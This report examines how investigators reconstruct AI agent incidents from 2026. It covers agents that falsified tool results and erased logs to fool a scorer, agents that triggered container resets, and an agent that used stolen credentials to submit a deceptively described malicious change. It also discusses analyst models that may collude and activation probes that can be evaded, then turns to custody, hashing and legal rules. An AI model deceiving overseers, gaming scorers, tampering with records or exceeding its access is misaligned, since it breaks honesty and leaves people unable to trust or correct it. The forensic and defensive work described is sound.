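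The agents worked together on ways to falsify evidence. At least a dozen developed techniques, and nearly a hundred tried them. On July 9, agents could only add false text to the real result of a command. By July 11, they could replace the whole result, and a few hours later they could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Some agents appear to have crashed their own runs while experimenting.

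At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded result, "SPOOFTEST", arrives immediately. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests like this one.

Agents that had already seen their answers also wanted to erase the evidence. Wijk and colleagues explain that faking new entries could make a later solution look legitimate but could not remove an earlier entry that exposed the cheating. Agents often edited or deleted the logs they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by another mechanism, and the investigators found no successful deletion or alteration of earlier transcript entries up to July 13.

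In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose in altering transcripts was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Whether this counts as anti-forensics is debatable, since no investigation was under way. But the agents thought the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers, much as an investigator would, and people later read the transcripts containing the falsified entries.

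The agents also described what they were doing in their chains of thought, and a search for attempts to disguise this reasoning found none. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why agents expected a scorer to read their actions but not their thoughts. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about them. The reasoning helped the investigators a great deal, because they could read an agent's announcement that its fake had worked, though an agent trying to deceive people might not have written this down.

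### What a falsified transcript can still prove

The agents' technique could show them only results that also appeared in the transcript, so an agent that faked a result read the fake too. A transcript falsified this way still accurately records what the model read and wrote, but it no longer reliably shows what happened on the machine.

Investigators can use such a transcript to replay the agent's decisions or recompute its activations, since both depend only on the text. But if the transcript shows a harmless test when the monitor disappeared, they can conclude only that the model wrote the test command. They need another record to find out whether the machine ran it. They can also run the command on a clean machine with the same files and compare the results, though a difference might have an innocent cause, such as a service that has changed since.

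The 7% figure is not the probability that a particular entry is false. The transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where others were sharing the techniques, so agents elsewhere probably had less opportunity. The known fakes are also a tiny fraction of the entries in those 96 transcripts. But an agent with something to hide would falsify the entry that mattered most, which is the one an investigator is most likely to rely on.

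### Why the investigators may have missed subtler cases

The search that found the 96 transcripts missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including falsification by the agent that had started the message board. Much of the activity ran in background programs, which the AI classifiers had trouble following. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls entirely, and the investigators noticed them only when they followed up on its results.

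If the search caught 80% of the transcripts with falsified calls, the true number would be about 120, or 9% of the total. If it caught half, the number would be 192, or 15%. Investigators could estimate the search's detection rate by adding known fakes to copies of clean transcripts and counting how many it finds. The estimate would apply only to fakes similar to the ones they added.

Successful tampering might leave nothing suspicious in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues think this probably did not happen, because they would expect to see intermediate attempts between crude tests and perfect concealment. They also saw no messages in which agents reported such a success, though they did not search for these thoroughly. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search that missed even some of the cruder cases. It is more reassuring that the known technique required preparations that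 were visible in the transcript, because an investigator can search for these even when the fake result looks convincing.

It is harder to rule out that an agent erased some of its own activity. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which removed recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. Some agents tried to trigger resets deliberately. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful reset would have erased the evidence of the attempt. They estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the activity of agents that had found the board. One agent wrote about seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending. The messages came from a period that a reset had erased.

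The investigation also covered only events up to July 13. After that date, agents broke further into OpenAI's research infrastructure and may have gained access to records they couldn't reach before. The investigators had no transcripts from that later attack, so their finding that no deletions succeeded applies only to the earlier period.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The best way to protect a record is to store it where the agent cannot change it. Some of the July agents edited logs inside their own containers, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which did not come from those logs. One agent realised this and wrote that the files were "not source of truth". But agents could also tamper with the software that ran their commands, so a recorder that worked correctly still stored false results.

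A developer therefore needs to protect records both where they originate and where they are stored. For the deleted monitor, the harness could record the command the model wrote, and the storage system could separately record which program deleted the file. If both records go to a machine that the agent has no credentials for, and that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, the agent would have to break into several systems to make both records show the same false account.

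Agents may gain the ability to alter a record after an incident begins. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly, since they had little reason to and every attempt the investigators saw had failed. Still, that copy alone can't prove what the board contained a week earlier. If OpenAI had regularly sent copies to a separate system, investigators could have compared them. Hashing, which gives each copy a short fingerprint, would have made any change easy to detect.

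### Comparing independent records

Faking one record is easier than faking every record of the same event. Schneider and colleagues describe experiments where students and professionals tried to falsify web browser and memory traces without anyone noticing. The participants found this difficult because each change created inconsistencies that they then had to fix elsewhere. Conlan and colleagues cite Geiger's study of commercial wiping tools, all of which left behind some data and a recognisable trace of their use. An AI agent may track many small inconsistencies better than a person can, but it still has to know which records exist and be able to change them.

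In the July investigation, the message board and the transcripts were partly independent records of the same activity, so the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts. Three of the messages appeared after their agent's transcript ended, so some transcripts were incomplete. Nobody could have learned this from those transcripts alone, because a transcript that ends early can look like one from an agent that finished.

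The check supports the conclusion that few authors were missing. If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. But the check provides little evidence about agents that rarely posted and none about agents that never did.

It also tested whether the transcripts were complete, not whether they were true. An agent that faked a command and then posted the result on the board would pass, because the message would appear in both records. To test for truth, investigators would have to compare tool calls in the transcript with separate records of what the machines did. A random sample of calls would not work well. If one call in 10,000 were false, a sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including a false one. Investigators should instead check every call their conclusion depends on.

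Investigators also had to check names on the message board, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers confirm that two messages came from the same author. By the end of July 13, nineteen agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. To identify the author of an unsigned message, investigators had to find the action that posted it. In most cases, the name did refer to a single agent.

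Wijk and colleagues checked their estimated times against a third kind of record, held by OpenAI. They asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Ten of these had clock readings in the transcript, which were accurate to within seconds. Estimates for the other ten were accurate to within a few minutes. The sample is small, but an agent that changed the clock on its own machine would not have changed OpenAI's records.

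### Relying on AI analysts

Comparing records on this scale takes more reading than people can do. Many of the July transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

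Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model that was helping the investigators examine the evidence. The investigators were in effect asking copies of a suspect for help, although these copies had a different task and had taken no part in the attack.

The analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure for an early draft. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Analysts also missed things. On the second visit, one tried to find who wrote 15 messages about the attack and found three writers, whereas a more detailed search by OpenAI found six in the same transcripts.

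The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first analyst's summary sounded too concerning, partly on the grounds that other agents had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model may repeat the bias of the first.

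Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts lied. They point out that GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and that reading about this might have encouraged the analysts to collude. The researchers noticed no specific lies but doubt they would have detected any. The faults they did find seem more likely to be ordinary errors, since several, such as the invented differences between datasets, protected nobody.

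This uncertainty most affects the reassuring findings. The conclusions that agents rarely tried to deceive people and never managed to alter old records depend largely on analysts not having overlooked or withheld anything, and an investigator cannot find omissions by reading only the passages an analyst selected. The findings that agents falsified transcripts or knew they were outside their task are more secure. An analyst that was too lenient, or deliberately protective, would have little reason to invent such evidence, and people can check these findings against the passages the analyst cites.

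Several precautions would help:

- have a program confirm that every quoted passage appears in the transcript
- include transcripts with known misconduct, to measure how much the analysts miss
- give part of the work to a model from another developer
- have people read randomly chosen passages as well as those the analysts recommend

Investigators cannot always use another model. According to The Record, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading AI models, but complained that the models' safety filters blocked the work. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version without the hacking filters. Outside investigators may therefore need a developer's help even to read the evidence, and the developer can most easily remove the filters from its own model.

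They also believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. If a single agent deleted a single file, people may be able to read the whole transcript themselves. That would remove the problem for the most important document, and AI analysts could still search the larger logs.

### How much weight activations can bear

An agent that can edit its transcripts cannot directly edit activations that investigators compute later from saved weights, but those activations can still be misleading. Researchers have shown that training or specially designed inputs can make a model's activations look harmless to a detector while the model misbehaves. Recomputed activations also depend on the recorded text, so if an agent managed to alter its old transcript entries, investigators would be computing activations for text the model had never read.

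Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the results of methods such as activation probing as forensic indicators, not automatic proof of a cause, because these methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Possible deception weakens a clean reading more than any other result, especially if the developer trained the model against the same detector. A developer could reserve some detectors for investigations so that the model doesn't learn to evade them during training. Even then, if the transcript and the storage system's log conflict about who deleted the monitor, a clean reading doesn't justify ignoring the conflict.

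## Custody, proof and who investigates

A developer may be confident it knows why an agent deleted its monitor and still fail to convince a regulator, a court or the public. These outsiders didn't see the evidence being collected, and the developer has a stake in what it shows. They therefore need a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it.

### Building an incident file

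ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers how to identify, collect and preserve digital evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the usual practice as hashing the evidence when acquiring it, storing it where nobody can change it and logging every transfer. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size, and changing a single letter in a transcript produces a completely different fingerprint.

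Under the ISO standard, each item gets a unique identifier. The custody record lists who had access to the item, when and where, as well as who took it out of storage, why and on whose authority. For any unavoidable change to the evidence, the record includes who made it and the justification.

For the deleted monitor, one incident file could hold everything that another team would need to repeat the investigation.

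| Part of the file | What to record along with its hash |
|---|---|
| Weights | Whether anyone has encrypted them since, and who holds the key |
| Transcript | The exact tokens, including hidden instructions and each version of a compacted context |
| File snapshot | The time of capture, and whether the machine was paused |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and any limits on which tokens the software could pick |
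| Software versions | Harness, serving software, drivers and type of GPU |

The developer can then list the five hashes in a small text file and hash that file too. This produces a single line that covers the whole incident file and reveals nothing about its contents, so the developer can send it to a regulator or an outside evaluator on the first day. A person who can alter both a transcript and its stored hash could otherwise hide the change, but they can't alter a line that somebody else already has.

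At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example takes less than two and a half minutes. Encryption changes a file's hash, so a developer who encrypts the weights should hash them first. Otherwise nobody can later show that the decrypted weights are the ones the agent ran on.

Analysts should work only on copies. Suppose a responder captures the transcript on Monday and an analyst copies it on Wednesday to run replays. If the log records both events and the hashes still match on Friday, a customer who lost data cannot plausibly suggest that the analyst swapped the transcript.

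Under the standard, results should also be repeatable, meaning that the same method and tools should give the same result. Replays of a language model won't match word for word, partly because of rounding differences, so investigators should state how much variation they expect. If the model deletes the monitor in 30 of 100 replays, a second laboratory running 100 more should get between about 17 and 43 deletions in 95% of cases. A result of 60 would suggest that the two laboratories' setups differed.

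### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with. The July agents that faked command results did so before the recorder stored them, so a hash of such a transcript would match even though the transcript was false.

Hashes also cannot show that a collection is complete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests, and found three incidents. In August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026. A perfect custody record for the first 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the missing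 set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up.

A developer can reduce the problem by hashing the full list of transcripts before anyone selects which ones to share. Outsiders who receive a few hundred can then at least check how many exist and ask about the rest.

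### Proving which model ran

An outside investigator usually can't hash the weights, because the developer holds them. The investigator sees a model's name and a version label, and the developer may have updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, which is a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it.

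To provide attestation, the server could return a signed receipt with every answer. The receipt would contain the time and the hashes of the weights, settings, prompt and output. After an incident, the customer could hand over the receipts, and the developer would have to produce weights that match the recorded hash.

A signature alone shows only what the server reported, and a dishonest operator or a compromised server could report the wrong weights. Some recent processors can measure the software loaded on them and sign the measurement with a key that the operator can't read, which would make a false receipt much harder to produce. Even then, a mismatched hash can have an innocent explanation. Developers often compress a model's weights to save memory, and the compressed copy has a different hash although it behaves almost identically.

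Without attestation, an outsider's findings depend on an assumption about which model the developer provided. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend grading each claim in a report by the access it was based on. In their hypothetical case of the financial assistant, the firm rates the poisoned training examples as high confidence because the model's provider examined them directly. It rates its own reconstruction of the deployment as medium confidence, and the behaviour seen from outside as low because the model has since changed.

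### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duties to keep and protect such evidence, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article mentions exact tokens, so a provider could comply with both and still be unable to replay an incident.

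Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The duty depends on whether the system caused the harm, so a provider can't wait until it knows whether the agent was misaligned or mistaken.

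Article 73(6) then requires the provider to investigate without delay, but the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators can still read logs, compute activations and run replays on a copy, because none of this changes the original. Retraining the only copy of the model to see whether the behaviour disappears, without telling the authorities first, would be a clear violation. Informing the authorities gives them a chance to object or secure a copy, but the provider doesn't need their permission, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the evidence survives.

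A quick repair is harder to classify. A developer that rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent another deletion might call this a corrective action, which the article also requires, rather than an investigation. But the repair could destroy the same evidence. The developer can avoid the question by saving an exact copy of the agent before changing it.

These rules will have little effect for some time. Articles 12 and 19 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, on which EU negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, move that date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments leave Article 73 in place but postpone the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so few reports under it are likely to be due before the new dates.

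An internal coding agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Article 55 is more relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code called for a "root cause analysis" of incidents, but that the EU had not explained how to conduct one or what information to use.

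### Evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, a party that offers a transcript must show that it is authentic. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For computer records, that evidence can describe the system that made them and show that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify such records in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, and the standard way to meet it is to show that the copy's hash matches the original's.

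A well-kept incident file can easily pass this test, but that establishes only its authenticity. The other side can still argue that the agent falsified the transcript before anyone recorded it.

An expert who interprets the evidence faces the stricter Rule 702. Since an amendment in December 2023, the party calling the expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

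- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

Judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. A count of deletions in repeated replays meets these standards fairly well, since another expert can run the same test and calculate the margin of error. A probe meant to detect an intention to avoid oversight does worse, because nobody has measured how often such tools fail on agents whose misalignment researchers did not create on purpose.

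A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting an AI tool's output, such as a written translation of the model's activations, without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the four conditions of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

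No court or regulator is known to have ruled on activation evidence about a model's motives. Until one does, a developer that relies mainly on activations can't predict whether a judge would let a jury hear that evidence.

### What would persuade outsiders

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, argued in 2025 that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to convince people outside the field. Almost anyone can understand a record of an agent breaking into a company, but few people can check a claim about a model's activations. A sceptic can also always reply that the tool used to read the activations reacted to the subject of the text rather than to a motive. Greenblatt thinks such tools are still valuable if they lead investigators to behaviour they can then demonstrate.

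An agent's behaviour is easy to see but doesn't show why the agent acted that way, as the benign cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* illustrate. A video of the deletion would convince everyone that the agent deleted its monitor, but they would still argue about why.

Supporters of a larger role for internal evidence can reply that it doesn't have to persuade anyone on its own. Suppose replays, training records and activations would each wrongly point to misalignment in one innocent case out of five. If their errors were independent, all three would do so in only one in 125. A jury that couldn't judge a probe of the activations might still be impressed that it agreed with the replays and the training records.

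Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar argument for the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It bases this on four claims that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training the current models received, and an alignment assessment.

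The four lines of argument together did not fully persuade Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could produce falsely reassuring evidence for several of the four arguments at once, so the arguments may be less independent than they look.

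The events of 2026 mostly support Greenblatt. The July attack alarmed legislators and the public without any published activation readings. When Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the attack by Claude Mythos 5, replays and fresh copies of the model provided clearer evidence than its activations did. But these acts were conspicuous. An agent that quietly did worse work on safety research might show no striking behaviour, and the case against it would then have to rely more on internal evidence.

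A more cynical objection is that none of this matters, because a developer would not withdraw a valuable model whatever the evidence. OpenAI did seal the main model involved in the July attack, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. But the main model had no paying customers, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the market even though some of its instances had joined the attack. The objection therefore has some force for commercial models. Even if a developer won't withdraw a model, a diagnosis helps it choose between a simple filter and retraining, and gives customers, legislators and courts a reason to act if the developer doesn't.

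### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Evidence is more persuasive if the people who interpret it don't work for the developer. METR published a proposal for independent investigations on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations in depth.

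METR's questions fall into two groups. Some concern the misbehaviour itself:

- which models were involved, in what conditions and with what safeguards
- how the agents' reasoning developed
- whether they tried to deceive people or worked together
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances

Investigators should also find out what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

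The day after METR published the proposal, METR and Redwood Research agreed on terms with OpenAI for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The table compares the proposal with those terms.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | All models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, for analysing the data |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing incidents | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, which OpenAI selected |
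| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | AI classifiers run over the training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months | Two days at first, six in the end |

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. Six closely resembled METR's, including those on the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed. A developer has an obvious interest in asking this, since the answer may shift attention from its model to the test, but the question also led to the useful finding about impossible tasks. The terms excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned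 fixes.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. To protect intellectual property, it removed the number of container resets and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

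### How OpenAI and its critics see the terms

OpenAI gave practical reasons for some of the limits. Its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, and it told the investigators there wasn't enough time or computing power to work out when every action happened. It had announced the inquiry as an assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident", which is narrower than METR's search for causes. It also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues themselves called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

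Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over what the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who compared the inquiry to an air crash investigation and argued that the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited one this way. According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, observe that everyone known to have examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and that works with outside groups such as METR.

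The critics are right about the scope, which did more damage than the redactions. Readers know which subjects OpenAI removed from the report, but nobody outside the company has investigated how the behaviour arose in training. Outside investigators also depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the company, even if they don't do so consciously. However, OpenAI let the August report include a great deal that was embarrassing to the company.

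### Access inside the companies

Some evaluators now want a permanent place inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

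On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under older terms, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

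Better access did not make the published evidence more complete. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers largely have to trust its judgement. They can check much more of what the October review says about Anthropic's risk report, because that report is public.

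Cotra, who also investigated the July attack, thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find the mistakes in an evaluator's reasoning or improve the methods. An incident file could ease the conflict with commercial secrecy, because a developer can publish the hashes of withheld items and let a second evaluator examine the same items later.

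Outsiders are in a stronger position when they produce the evidence themselves. The UK AI Security Institute ran the 43 tests in which Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked real systems, so it did not have to ask Anthropic what had happened. The institute and Anthropic published separate reports on the incident on the same day in October. But the institute was not neutral, because it had deliberately given the model internet access.

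### Investigators with legal powers

Legislators in the United States have begun to ask for evidence directly. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and gave it until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He described OpenAI's decision to continue testing as reckless. METR's president told the subcommittee on September 30 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Six members of the House proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors that the Department of Commerce would accredit, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These audits would examine security rather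 than motive, but accredited auditors would at least have a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's invitation.

The European Commission has had such powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, appoint independent experts to do so and fine companies that refuse. It could try to use these powers to investigate the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside systems.

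Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission might have no power to make OpenAI unseal the main model from the July attack, a research model the company never meant to release.
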